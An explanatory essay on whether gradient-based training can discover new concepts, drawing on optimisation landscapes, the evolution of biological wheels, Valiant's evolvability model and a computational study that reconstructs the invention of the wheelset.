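# Can Gradient Descent Discover the Concepts That People Invent?

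## What do gradient descent, local search and discovering a concept mean?

Gradient descent is the method engineers use to train almost all neural networks, including those behind today's language models and image generators. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, which engineers don't choose by hand. Training starts them at more or less random values and changes them a little at a time, each time in the direction that reduces the network's errors on a set of examples.

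People disagree about whether such a procedure can arrive at new ideas. The usual test cases are inventions such as the wheel and mathematical concepts such as zero or homology (a way of counting the holes in a shape using algebra). Sceptics hold that ideas like these require a deliberate search among very different possibilities, satisfying several constraints at once, or the foresight to continue when nothing is improving. They argue that small steps down a slope provide none of these. Their opponents answer that evolution, which is also a blind search by small steps, produced the human brain. The two sides often mean different things by "search" and "discover", so these terms need to be defined first.

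### How gradient descent works

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights; θ stands for the whole list of them. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. To compute it, the training program compares the network's output on each example with the correct answer, scores the difference and averages the scores. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore moves all of them at once in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard update rule, which in its simplest form reads:

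θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate or step size, sets how far each step goes. Engineers usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small sample of the data, called a mini-batch, which makes the direction slightly noisy. Many training programs also add momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The rule still uses only slopes at the parameters' current and past values, so it has no information about the loss farther away.

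For example, suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1.5 on the one-parameter function f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x, with step size 0.05. The slope at any x is 4x³ − 4x + 0.3. At x = 1.5 the slope is 7.8, so the first step has length 0.05 × 7.8 = 0.39 and moves x to 1.11. The slope there is only about 1.33, and the next step ends near 1.04. The steps keep shrinking as the slope approaches zero, and x settles near 0.96, where f is about −0.71.

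The function is lower at x = −1.04, where its value is about −1.31. But a hill with its top near x = 0.08 separates the two valleys, so any gradual route from 0.96 to −1.04 has to go up before it goes down. The bottom of the shallow valley is a local minimum, lower than everything close by, and the bottom of the deep one is the global minimum. Starting at x = 0 would have led straight into the deep valley. Starting at 1.5 with step size 0.2 would also have led there, but only by luck, since the rule uses no information about the deeper valley. The first step would land at −0.06, just past the top of the hill, and the rest would be downhill.

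### Saddle points and plateaus

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that the two valleys are a misleading guide to networks with millions of parameters. Many researchers used to fear that such a network would get stuck in the first mediocre valley it reached, a fear the paper traced to intuitions about low dimensions. A point of zero slope is a local minimum only if the ground rises from it in every direction. If a fair coin toss decided whether each direction went up or down, ten directions would all go up about once in a thousand times, and a hundred directions about once in 10³⁰. Real directions are not independent coin tosses, but the paper drew on results from physics about random surfaces, where the chance also shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the loss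 is already close to the lowest possible. On this account, a flat point with a high loss is almost certainly a saddle point, from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass.

In experiments with small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, flat points with higher loss had a larger share of directions in which the loss decreased.

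A saddle point does not normally trap gradient descent, but it can slow it down for a long time. Dauphin and colleagues illustrate the shape with the surface 5x² − y². Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, again with step size 0.05. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.1. The value drops from 5 to almost zero within ten steps, but after fifty steps it has reached only −0.014. It then falls faster, and y passes 1 at the seventy-third step. The steps were always in the right direction, but near the saddle point they were so small that someone who stopped the run at step forty could have mistaken it for a minimum. A region like this, with almost no slope, is called a plateau.

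This is still the common view, with reservations. Lavie and colleagues write that researchers believe bad local minima are rare in high dimensions and saddle points are the obstacle, and that mini-batch noise and momentum help training escape these saddle points. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, are more guarded, because the argument from physics rests on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks. One set of proofs rules out bad local minima, but only for one type of loss and for "linear" networks, which lack the nonlinear parts that make real networks useful. Deeper networks can also have saddle points from which no direction curves clearly downward, and these are harder to escape. Even networks with only two layers can have local minima, which are the subject of *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*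 (2026).

Extra dimensions also help because a network with millions of parameters usually has a way around a hill, which is impossible with only one parameter. When researchers train a network twice from different starting points, the loss often rises along the straight line between the two solutions, like the hill in the one-parameter example. But Huang and Deng report that a winding path along which the loss stays low tends to join them.

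Plateaus matter more than hills in a discussion of concepts, because the network can change at the end of one. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes training that starts from small random values and passes one saddle point after another. The loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network appears to become more complex each time. Researchers have proved this for some simple settings, but it remains open for the whole course of training in deep networks. Dauphin and colleagues describe a case in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network. At first the student's internal units all compute nearly the same thing, and the loss hardly moves. The plateau ends when the units start to differ from one another and match the teacher's. Progress can also build up gradually without showing in the loss, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026)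 notes of earlier work on parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether a count of ones is odd or even.

Even in the simplest networks, it is not fully clear how gradient descent behaves around flat points. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) describes a structure like a valley floor that contains all the flat points of a linear network. Its observations suggest that gradient descent moves toward this structure and then follows it down to the global minimum. However, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that, for a chain of linear units with one unit in each layer, the time gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. So even if a landscape has no traps, training may not make progress in the time available.

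### Near in weights, far in ideas

Gradient descent takes small steps in the space of parameters, but these aren't necessarily small steps in the space of ideas.

A small change in a network's weights can greatly change its output. In a chain of a hundred units that each multiply their input by one weight, the output equals the input if every weight is 1, but is nearly 14,000 times the input if every weight is 1.1. A large change in the weights can also leave the output unchanged. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the weights leading into such a unit are multiplied by a thousand and the weights leading out of it are divided by a thousand, the parameters move a long way but the network computes exactly the same function. Huang and Deng mention this rescaling as a reason to distrust simple measures of how steep or flat the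 landscape is around a solution. Natural gradient descent, a variant of the method, measures a step by how much the model's behaviour changes rather than how far the weights move.

A network can also classify two images differently when their pixel values are almost the same. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* describes a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a slight, carefully chosen change to the image.

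Which candidates count as near each other depends on the representation, meaning how the candidates are written down. Seven and eight are next to each other on the number line, but in binary they are 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four digits. Zero and eight, 0000 and 1000, differ in only one. A search that flips one binary digit at a time therefore visits the same numbers in quite a different order from a search that adds or subtracts one.

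Lavie and colleagues show the effect for gradient descent itself. They fit a curve as a sum of polynomials, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. With the standard scaling, a high-degree polynomial, which is wigglier, needs a larger coefficient than a constant does to contribute equally. Gradient descent therefore fits the smooth parts first, then uses the wigglier polynomials to fit what is left. Rescaling the polynomials changes the strength of this preference but not the set of possible curves.

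Whether a path of small improvements leads to a concept depends on the representation being changed. Someone who says that a sledge cannot turn into a cart by small improvements is talking about changes to the parts of a vehicle. The weights of a network that designs vehicles are a different representation with different neighbours, so a path may exist in either representation without existing in the other.

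### Local and deliberate, outer and inner

A hypothesis space is the set of all models, designs or theories that a search could in principle reach. The landscape is this space with each candidate's loss (or, in biology, its fitness) pictured as height. Local search moves only from the current candidate to a nearby one, guided by how good the nearby ones are. Some textbooks use the term "local search" only for problems with separate, countable candidates and classify gradient descent separately, but gradient descent is local in the sense that matters to this dispute.

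Deliberate search can propose candidates far from the current one, look ahead to their consequences, and backtrack when an approach fails. A commenter on *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* gives the example of an engineer who first chooses between whole designs, such as a cantilever bridge and a suspension bridge, and then works on the smaller problems that the chosen design creates. With a larger budget, the engineer works out several designs and compares them. Engineers don't get from a cantilever bridge to a suspension bridge by moving one beam at a time and requiring each intermediate bridge to be better than the last.

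Constraint satisfaction means finding values for several variables that meet a list of conditions all at once.

Training a network is a search through possible weights. The trained network may also search through possible moves, plans or proofs when it works on a problem. Training is the outer search, and the trained system's search is the inner search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training algorithm the "base optimizer". It calls a trained model a "mesa-optimizer" if the model searches through options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition requires the model itself to search. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't count as an optimizer because its designer did the searching. On the paper's account, an ordinary image classifier is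 like the bottle cap in this respect, unlike a network that predicts the results of several plans and chooses among them.

They illustrate the two levels with evolution and the human brain. Evolution selected brains, and brains then invented things that evolution had not produced, such as computers. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* applies the comparison to current systems. It likens gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning (what a language model learns from its input text while its weights stay fixed) to human learning.

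A local outer search can therefore, in principle, produce a system whose inner search is not local. Whether gradient descent does produce such systems, and how good they are, are separate questions. If a trained system finds a new theorem by trying thousands of approaches, we should credit the theorem to the system's search and credit gradient descent with finding the system.

### Three senses of discovery

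The weakest sense of discovery is optimising within a description that someone has supplied. In the curve-fitting example, Lavie and colleagues chose the polynomials and the method found the coefficients. The result may be surprising, but the supplied description already included every possible answer. Similarly, a program that varies the radius of a disc until a cart rolls well has discovered a good radius, but whoever supplied the disc already had the concept of a wheel.

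In a stronger sense, discovering a concept means forming an internal representation, so that the learner responds to a category or structure that nobody spelled out for it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate about the pace of AI, Tsvi says that children learn to think of chairs largely by themselves and only later attach the word "chair" to the concept. Tsvi denies that current language models learn this way.

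The strongest sense of discovering a concept is introducing an explicit one, which its originator can state and others can then use on new problems. A sceptic in the discussion of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) gives an example that would qualify, a language model that had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature, which measure how a curve or surface bends. Filling out a long list of properties of mathematical spaces, some of them perhaps new and useful, would not much impress this sceptic.

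One case in between is an experiment cited by Abram, Tsvi's opponent in the debate. Researchers trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the models could sometimes write out the function's code. The models had evidently formed a representation of the function and could make it explicit. But the researchers already had the function, and the models could already write code, so this falls short of introducing a concept.

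Tsvi thinks an explicit concept does not have to be new to the world, and separates originating an idea from being the first to have it. Someone who reinvents the wheel without ever having seen or heard of one has still originated the idea. This standard is reasonable but awkward to apply to language models, because their training text already describes so many of the concepts that people have invented.

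The answer to the title question depends on which of these one means. Gradient descent can certainly optimise within a supplied description, because that is what its update rule does. Whether it forms internal representations worth calling concepts has to be settled by experiments on trained networks. The main dispute is about explicit concepts, where it also matters whether training alone produced the concept or a trained system found it by searching.

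### The sceptical argument

The case against gradient descent fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Gradient descent moves locally: each step goes from the current parameters to nearby ones, in a direction that the slope determines.
2. Some concepts have no improving path to them. On every route there, things get worse for a while or stay the same.
3. People reach those concepts by reasoning.
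4. So gradient descent cannot reach some concepts that people can.

The first premise is true of the weights, at least when the steps are small. We can't judge the second without knowing which space the path is supposed to run through. The argument is valid only if that is the space in which gradient descent takes its steps, so a gap in the path through cart-makers' tools does not by itself show that there is a gap in the path through a network's weights.

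Some psychologists reject the picture of reasoning behind the third premise. *Local search and the evolution of world models* (*Topics in Cognitive Science*, 2023) argues that people, too, develop their understanding of the world by making small random changes to the model they already have, recombining parts of it and keeping what works. On this view, nobody searches the whole space of theories for the best one. If that is right, people reached the concepts of zero and homology by local search, so there is at least one representation in which small steps can lead to them.

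Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only for the outer search. If gradient descent has no path to a concept, it might still find a system that reasons, and that system might then reach the concept in the way the third premise says people do.

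## Why did evolution make so few wheels?

The second premise of the sceptical argument needs an example of something useful that no path of small improvements reaches. Wheels seem to be one, because people put them on most of what they move over land and no animal has grown any. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that, as far as biologists knew, evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel only three times.

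He contrasts this record with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can design one part to work with another that doesn't exist yet, and they can change several interdependent parts at once. Natural selection has no foresight. A mutation (a copying error in a gene) spreads because it helps its carriers now, in combination with the genes that are already common.

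*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* also gives formulas for how slow this is. Suppose the carriers of a mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. In a population of N, the mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it happens. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and doing so takes about 768 generations, or nearly 20,000 years for humans.

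Parts that depend on each other take longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. So B usually spreads only after A is common, and an adaptation with many such parts can take millions of years.

Commenters on the essay noted that the formula for the chance of spreading is an approximation for small advantages and assumes a constant population. Yudkowsky granted that selection would already favour B significantly once half the population had A. The larger limitation is that these formulas measure speed, and the essay accepts that an adaptation that takes several million years still arrives. The small number of wheels, by contrast, suggests that evolution hardly reaches some designs at all, so it matters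 why there are so few.

### The wheels that exist

When readers asked which three wheels he meant, Yudkowsky named ATP synthase and the bacterial flagellum, and said he had forgotten the third.

ATP synthase is the enzyme that makes most of the ATP cells use to power their chemistry. It sits in a membrane that has more protons (hydrogen ions) on one side than on the other. As protons flow through the enzyme, they turn a ring of proteins, and a shaft fixed to the ring turns inside a stationary head. The turning shaft keeps changing the head's shape, and the head joins a phosphate to a smaller molecule, ADP, to make ATP.

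The bacterial flagellum is a corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor at its base. Protons, or sodium ions in some species, flow into the cell and drive the motor, which spins the tail like a propeller. In passages that a student highlighted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2025), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould recalls that biologists used to assume the tail waved to and fro, and adds that the motor can run in reverse.

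Three is about right, though a biologist today could defend a slightly higher count. Archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, swim with rotating tails that evolved separately. In 2015 Shrivastava, Lele and Berg reported that a rotary motor also drives the gliding of *Flavobacterium*, a bacterium that crawls over surfaces. In some clams and snails, tiny beating hairs turn a loose rod in the gut, which winds up strings of mucus containing food. It isn't clear whether the rod turns continuously. On the other hand, the flagellar motor resembles ATP synthase in structure, so those two may not have evolved entirely independently.

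How these wheels arose is more informative than their number. ATP synthase seems to have formed when two structures that already had other functions came together. The tails of archaea appear to descend from hair-like fibres on cell surfaces. The bacterial flagellum shares components with the syringe-like structure that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. Biologists call it exaptation when a structure that evolved for one purpose takes on another.

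The path to a wheel need not run through half-wheels, even if half a wheel is useless as a wheel. The biologist Richard Dawkins uses the term "argument from personal incredulity" for the mistake of concluding that there were no intermediate stages because you can't think of any. He applies it to creationists, who used to cite the flagellum as something that could not have evolved. Anyone who infers from the shape of a finished design that small steps can't lead to it risks the same mistake.

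### Could an animal grow a wheel?

Dawkins nevertheless thinks wheels on animals may be a real case of a missing path. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes an article he wrote for *The Sunday Times* in 1996, suggesting that the wheel lies on "the other side of a deep valley". Height here represents fitness, so animals would have to become less fit before they could evolve wheels. Live Science compares the wheel with the eye, which evolved several times. A wheel that doesn't turn is no use to an animal, but even a patch of light-sensitive cells helps. A patch at the bottom of a pit also shows where the light comes from, and a pit with a narrow opening forms an image.

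The same article by Dawkins also notes that blood vessels and nerves running into a freely rotating organ would twist into knots. Gould had asked in "Kingdoms Without Wheels" (1981), quoted in *Counterfactual Question of the Day*, how blood and nerve impulses could cross the gap between an axle and a living wheel. Food and oxygen can seep into something as small as a flagellum, but according to the passages on Hypothesis, a wheel as large as a human foot has too little surface to supply the living matter inside it. Gould concludes that animals can't build wheels from the parts nature provides.

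The sceptic's argument against local search requires a valley, meaning that a good design exists but small steps don't reach it. If a living wheel would starve for lack of a blood supply, no good design exists, and even an engineer with unlimited foresight would fail if restricted to living tissue. So Gould's explanation, to the extent that it rests on blood and nerves, isn't evidence against local search.

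The supply problem may have solutions, however. The physiologist Jared Diamond pointed out in *Nature* in 1983 that animals already grow parts without blood or nerves, such as claws, hair and scales, and asked why they had not grown wheels the same way. Excerpts from his article appear in *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (alpines, 1983), a post on an online joke forum. Science Musings (1993) adds that engineers routinely pass electricity and fluids across rotating joints, and that nature could in principle do the same.

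Muscles are another obstacle. A muscle pulls on both parts it moves, so it can't turn a wheel directly. But it could turn one through a crank, or an animal could push itself along on unpowered wheels as a skater does. No one has shown that a wheeled animal is impossible or described a convincing series of ancestors for one.

### Would wheels be of any use?

Diamond's own answer was that animals are better off without wheels. He drew on the paper "Why the Wheels Won't Go" (1983), in which the anatomist Michael LaBarbera asked why animals should not evolve wheels, rather than why they could not.

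Wheels use less energy than legs on roads, but they work badly on much natural ground. In the table that alpines copied from Diamond's article, a person on a bicycle uses 0.15 calories per gram of weight per kilometre, and the same person walking uses 0.75. Diamond considered a rat with retractable roller skates on its paws. The skates would sink into soft ground, and rolling resistance on sand is ten to fifteen times what it is on concrete. Small wheels also can't climb obstacles about as high as themselves, and a rat or an ant would meet such obstacles on most ground. In vegetation the rat would have to keep turning. Diamond expected it to have its skates retracted most of the time.

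The sea has none of these obstacles, yet fish don't have propellers. Diamond's explanation was that fins are more efficient, which makes it puzzling that engineers didn't build them. Ship propellers turn about 60% of the power supplied to them into thrust, whereas a flexible fin that beats from side to side can reach 96 to 98%.

People have also given up wheels when the conditions for them disappeared. Carts and chariots were common in the Middle East and North Africa under the Roman Empire, but after the roads decayed, people who knew about wheels switched to camels. Gould used this history to argue that both cultural and biological adaptation mean fitting local conditions, and that the wheel is not a stage everyone has to pass through.

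Some animals do roll when it helps them. The caterpillar of the mother-of-pearl moth curls into a hoop when startled and rolls away at 40 times its walking speed, for up to five turns, according to New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *The Straight Dope*. The caterpillar has no axle, so it isn't a wheel in the relevant sense. Bacteria do have rotating propellers. They are so small that water is effectively thick and sticky for them, and at that scale a rotating propeller works better than a flapping fin. This fits Diamond's explanation well, but it fits Gould's equally well, because a bacterium's propeller doesn't need a blood supply.

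A sceptic could reply that wheels are of little use only because there are no roads. On this view, wheels and roads together would be an excellent design, but evolution can't assemble it because each is of little use without the other, as with genes A and B. Roads also face an obstacle unrelated to small steps. Natural selection would often work against road-builders even if wheels already existed, because their roads would also help their competitors.

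The absence of wheeled animals supports the second premise only if wheels would have benefited some animal, that animal could have grown them, and no series of viable ancestors led to them. Dawkins makes the third condition plausible. Diamond and LaBarbera give good reasons to doubt the first for most habitats, and if they are right, evolution missed little by not producing wheels. The scarcity of wheels is therefore weak evidence about what local search can find.

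The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Every organism in a line of descent has to be viable, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, whereas someone working on a theory can go through a dozen versions that contradict themselves and keep only the thirteenth. This difference between evolution and human thought is real but narrower than it sounds. An organism can be viable without being fitter than its ancestors, so changes that make no difference to fitness can spread by chance, and sometimes slightly harmful ones do. Intermediate stages can also be viable because they do some other job, as the ancestors of the flagellum did. Evolution did eventually lead to wheeled vehicles by producing engineers, but it was an inner search, the engineers' own thinking, that found the design.

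### From genes to weights

Even if evolution can't make wheels, gradient descent doesn't necessarily have the same limits. Both are local searches without foresight, but they find their next step in different ways.

Mutations are random with respect to what would help, whereas gradient descent computes the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a network with a million weights, a small random step that happens to reduce the loss reduces it on average by less than a thousandth as much as a step of the same length down the gradient. A large population doesn't make up the difference, since the best of a million random steps would still reduce the loss only about a two-hundredth as much as the gradient step.

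The problem of genes A and B also changes. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two weights, a and b, and the product should be 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so b hardly matters while a is close to zero. Start both at 0.01 with a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent at first increases both by about 10% a step, and both pass 0.9 at the fifty-fifth step. Neither weight has to wait for the other to finish. (Had both started at exactly zero, neither would ever have moved.)

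Gradient descent therefore has part of an ability that Yudkowsky attributes only to human designers, because every step changes all the interdependent parts at once. But it lacks their foresight, because the slopes measure only the effects of slight changes to the current weights. Nothing in the calculation favours a part that will become useful only after a later change.

Deutsch's requirement of viability doesn't carry over in its strict form either. Training can continue from a network with a terrible loss, and the loss can even rise for a while because of mini-batch noise, momentum or too large a step. But gradient descent needs a slope, and a plateau can leave it without one even where every intermediate network would be "viable".

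A training step also takes much less time than a generation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that waiting 768 rounds for a 3% improvement might be sensible if each round were quick. A training run can have a hundred thousand steps or more, each adjusting every weight.

The two processes also differ in what they change. CuriousApe11 (2023) argued in a forum question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, that natural selection shapes the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which it learns. For neural networks, engineers choose the architecture and the starting state, and gradient descent is the learning rule. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to the learning an animal does during its life. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI in mind, replied that this is basically correct, but that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker,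 thinks learning within a lifetime matters less.

The size of the genome supports Byrnes's side. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, so it can't list the strengths of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. It has to specify a way of growing and training a brain instead. Most of what a brain learns is lost when the person dies, unless other people have learned it. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it changes the weights directly and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

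In "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope used this difference to object to the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other animals. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead when culture let each generation pass on what it had learned, which removed a bottleneck that AI training never had. His reasoning also applies to wheels. If training a network resembles learning within a lifetime, we should compare it with human learners, who did make wheels. This shows that evolution's failures are a poor guide to the limits of gradient descent, but not that gradient descent learns as well as a brain does.

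Buckman's comparison of gradient descent with evolution applies to a different question, about systems that keep learning after training. Charlie Steiner similarly replied to CuriousApe11 that evolution may be the better analogy for systems that learn how to learn. Another reply proposed an analogue from biology that involves one of the few real wheels. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight when its flagella turn one way and tumbles into a new direction when they turn the other way. It tumbles less when conditions are improving, so it drifts toward food. This is close to following a gradient, except that the bacterium estimates the slope by moving around, while a training program calculates it.

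### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant offered a way to compare evolution and learning without analogies. In "Evolvability" (2009) he treats an organism as a function that maps each set of conditions to a response, and assumes that there is an ideal function giving the best response every time. If f is the ideal, r is the organism's function, and both give +1 for "respond" and −1 for "don't respond", the organism's performance is

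Perf(r) = average of f(x) · r(x) over the conditions x that occur.

This value is 1 for an organism that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Each generation has a limited number of mutants and a limited number of experiences on which to compare them. If some mutants do better by more than a set tolerance, one of them takes over. Otherwise, the successor is one that does about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if some representation and some scheme of mutations can get close to any ideal in the class, from any starting point, in a number of generations that grows at most polynomially with the number of conditions.

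For example, suppose a cell should respond only when two particular chemicals are both present, and every combination of chemicals is equally common. A cell that always responds has performance −0.5. A mutant that responds only when the first chemical is present has 0.5, and a further mutant that also requires the second has 1. Each step helps, and Valiant proved that functions of this type are evolvable when all combinations are equally common. Now suppose the cell should respond when exactly one of the two chemicals is present, which is a small case of parity. Always responding scores 0, and so does responding whenever the first chemical is present, or whenever the second is, so the first step no longer helps. Parity over many possible chemicals is not evolvable.

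Valiant showed that anything evolvable can also be learned by a statistical query algorithm, which uses only averages over the data. Vitaly Feldman (2008) then showed that evolution in Valiant's model is exactly as powerful as a learner whose only feedback is roughly how well its guesses correlate with the right answers. So evolution is a form of learning with unusually poor feedback, and it shares the limits of learners that rely on averages.

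Valiant's definition allows any representation, so a proof that a class of functions is not evolvable covers every choice of genes and mutations. That makes it a much stronger result than a count of wheels. But such a proof shows only that no single scheme can reach every function in the class. It can't show that a particular design, such as the wheel, is out of reach, because a scheme can trivially reach any one function by starting with it.

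## Can gradient descent design a wheel?

Engineers have tested on a computer whether small improvements can lead to a wheel. In his workshop slides *Re-inventing the Wheel*, the aerospace engineer Kai James (2019) asked whether a gradient-based process could evolve wheeled mechanisms. He later published an answer with another engineer, Lee Alacoque, and the historian Richard Bulliet. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) describes a program that turns a solid wooden roller into two wheels joined by an axle.

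### From a roller to a wheelset

The program divides a cube of space 37.5 centimetres wide into 104 × 104 × 104 small cubes, or 1,124,864 in all. It can adjust the density of each small cube from almost empty to solid wood. It can also adjust three numbers that give the point where the cart's weight presses on the roller. The space holds only half of the roller, since the other half is its mirror image.

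The objective, which serves as the loss, is the sum of the force needed to push a 100-kilogram cart and the compliance, which measures how much the structure deforms under its load. The program must minimize this sum while filling at most 3% of the space with wood. A solid roller as wide as the finished wheels would fill nearly two-thirds of the space, so the design can use only about 5% as much wood as the roller.

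The search method is a relative of gradient descent called the method of moving asymptotes. At each iteration it uses the slopes at the current design to set up a simpler, approximate problem, solves that, and moves to the solution. The search is clearly local, because Alacoque and colleagues limited the size of each step. In one iteration, no density setting could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the load could move less than a centimetre in any direction.

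Gradient descent works only if the design can change by small amounts, but a carpenter either leaves a piece of wood in place or cuts it away. The program therefore allows intermediate densities but makes them inefficient. A cube at half density uses half the wood but has only an eighth of the stiffness, so good designs end up with cubes that are nearly full or nearly empty. The program also spreads the load smoothly over neighbouring cubes, so that moving it slightly changes the objective slightly. According to the paper, no earlier method of this type could have handled the problem.

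The run began with a plain cylinder. Two grooves appeared and grew deeper, the middle narrowed to an axle, and the ends became wheels. Around iteration 300 the objective dropped noticeably because the program moved the cart's points of contact outward, toward the wheels, which made the structure deform less. The run ended after 776 iterations, when no density setting was changing by more than 0.001. It took 9 hours and 38 minutes on a computing cluster, or about 45 seconds per iteration.

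The paper describes each design along the way as a small improvement on the one before. This is true of the overall trend, but the objective went up and down in places, which the authors attribute to the difficulty of adjusting the densities and the position of the load together.

### Why a thinner axle helps

In the simulated cart, the roller turns inside sockets under the load, and the person pushing has to overcome the friction there. In one full turn, the cart moves forward by the circumference of the wheel, while the surfaces in the socket slide past each other only by the circumference of the axle. If the axle is a tenth as thick as the wheel, the surfaces slide only a tenth as far as the cart travels, so pushing takes roughly a tenth of the force.

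Let r be the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel, m the mass of the cart without its wheels, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction in the socket. The pushing force is then

P = m g μ r / √(1 + μ²(1 − r²))

The square root corrects for the direction of the pressure on the axle, which is not exactly vertical while someone is pushing. With μ = 0.3, this correction changes the result by less than 5%.

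For a 100-kilogram cart and μ = 0.3, a roller with no axle (r = 1) needs a force of 294 newtons. Dragging the cart over a surface with the same friction would take the same force, so putting a plain roller in sockets doesn't reduce the force by itself. It helps, according to the paper, because people can smooth and grease a socket but not a whole path. Narrowing the part in the socket by 10% reduces the force to 263 newtons. The force is 142 newtons when that part has half the wheel's radius, and 28 newtons when it has a tenth.

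The force falls all the way from r = 1 to r = 0, so no intermediate design is worse than the one before it. A partly carved axle is useful, just as a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful to an animal without eyes. Someone who carved a shallow groove for another reason, such as clearing stones on the path, would find the cart easier to push and have a reason to carve deeper.

Minimizing the force under this formula, however, leads to an impossible design, because the force reaches zero only when the axle has no thickness. In a separate series of runs with different weights on the two halves of the objective, the program drove the force to zero when nearly all the weight was on the pushing force. In the main run, the compliance term prevented this, because a very thin axle bends too much. The model of the finished wheelset used for a strength test has an axle radius of 3.7 centimetres and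 a wheel radius of 17 centimetres, so r is about 0.22.

### What the optimiser was given

The authors openly say that they worked backwards. They started with the known shape of a wheel and axle, then looked for an objective, a starting design and a set of supports that would lead the program to that shape. They add that the program has no explicit knowledge of the wheel. Both statements are true, but much of the wheel's design is already built into the set-up.

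Roundness is built in, because a filter converts every candidate into a shape that a lathe could produce, so the search space contains no square or lopsided rollers. The grooves are also partly built in. The program clears a ring of empty space around the roller wherever the cart rests on it, to keep the load on the surface of the wood, so a groove forms automatically when the load moves toward the centre.

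Even the position of the wheels follows from the set-up. The simulated ground supports only the outer fifth of each half of the roller, so the wood has to reach the ground near the ends. The pushing force depends only on the position of the load, because the formula treats the wheel's radius as fixed. The researchers worked out by hand that a thin axle gives leverage, and the program only had to use it.

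The formula also has no term for bumps, soft ground or bends. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, James says that rollers need flat, firm, level ground and a straight path, which he thinks ancient mines could have provided. On a bend, the outer wheel has farther to go than the inner one, so if both are fixed to the same axle, one has to drag. The formula doesn't account for this drag.

Some of this help is fair, because a human inventor would have had it too. Tree trunks are already round, and people can feel when a cart becomes easier to push without using a formula. But no inventor had a ring of wood disappear whenever the load moved, or ground that touched only the ends of the roller. Even with this help, the program had a large search to do, and the result is recognisable. It had to find how thin to make the axle, where along it the cart should rest, and how to arrange the wood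 between the cart and the ground.

The simulation also covers only one part of the paper's theory, the change from a roller in sockets to a one-piece wheelset. In the paper's theory, people first used free rollers laid on the ground under a load. Someone then added sockets to hold the rollers under the cart. After that the rollers developed axles, and several centuries later people made wheels that turned independently of the axle.

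Neither the step before nor the step after reduces the pushing force. Free rollers hardly slide, so adding sockets makes the load harder to push. Sockets save people from carrying used rollers round to the front, but the objective doesn't include that labour. Making the wheels turn separately doesn't change the force, since the formula is the same for both designs. Separate wheels are better at turning corners and put less stress on the axle. In the strength test, on a scale where wood fails at 1, the highest stress was 0.56 for the one-piece wheelset and 0.43 for separate wheels. The program could not have found that improvement, because it describes a single solid piece and its objective ignores breakage. The researchers made the two-part version themselves.

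The pushing force rises from the free rollers to the sockets, falls from the sockets to the wheelset, and stays the same from the wheelset to the separate wheel. The simulation covers only the middle step. It is good evidence against the claim that no intermediate stage between a roller and an axle is useful, because the intermediate stages help for reasons of ordinary mechanics, which would apply to a carpenter as well. It offers no path of small improvements for the other two steps. An objective that counted the labour of moving rollers, or broken axles, might provide one, but someone would have to think of including it.

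### Looking for roundness instead

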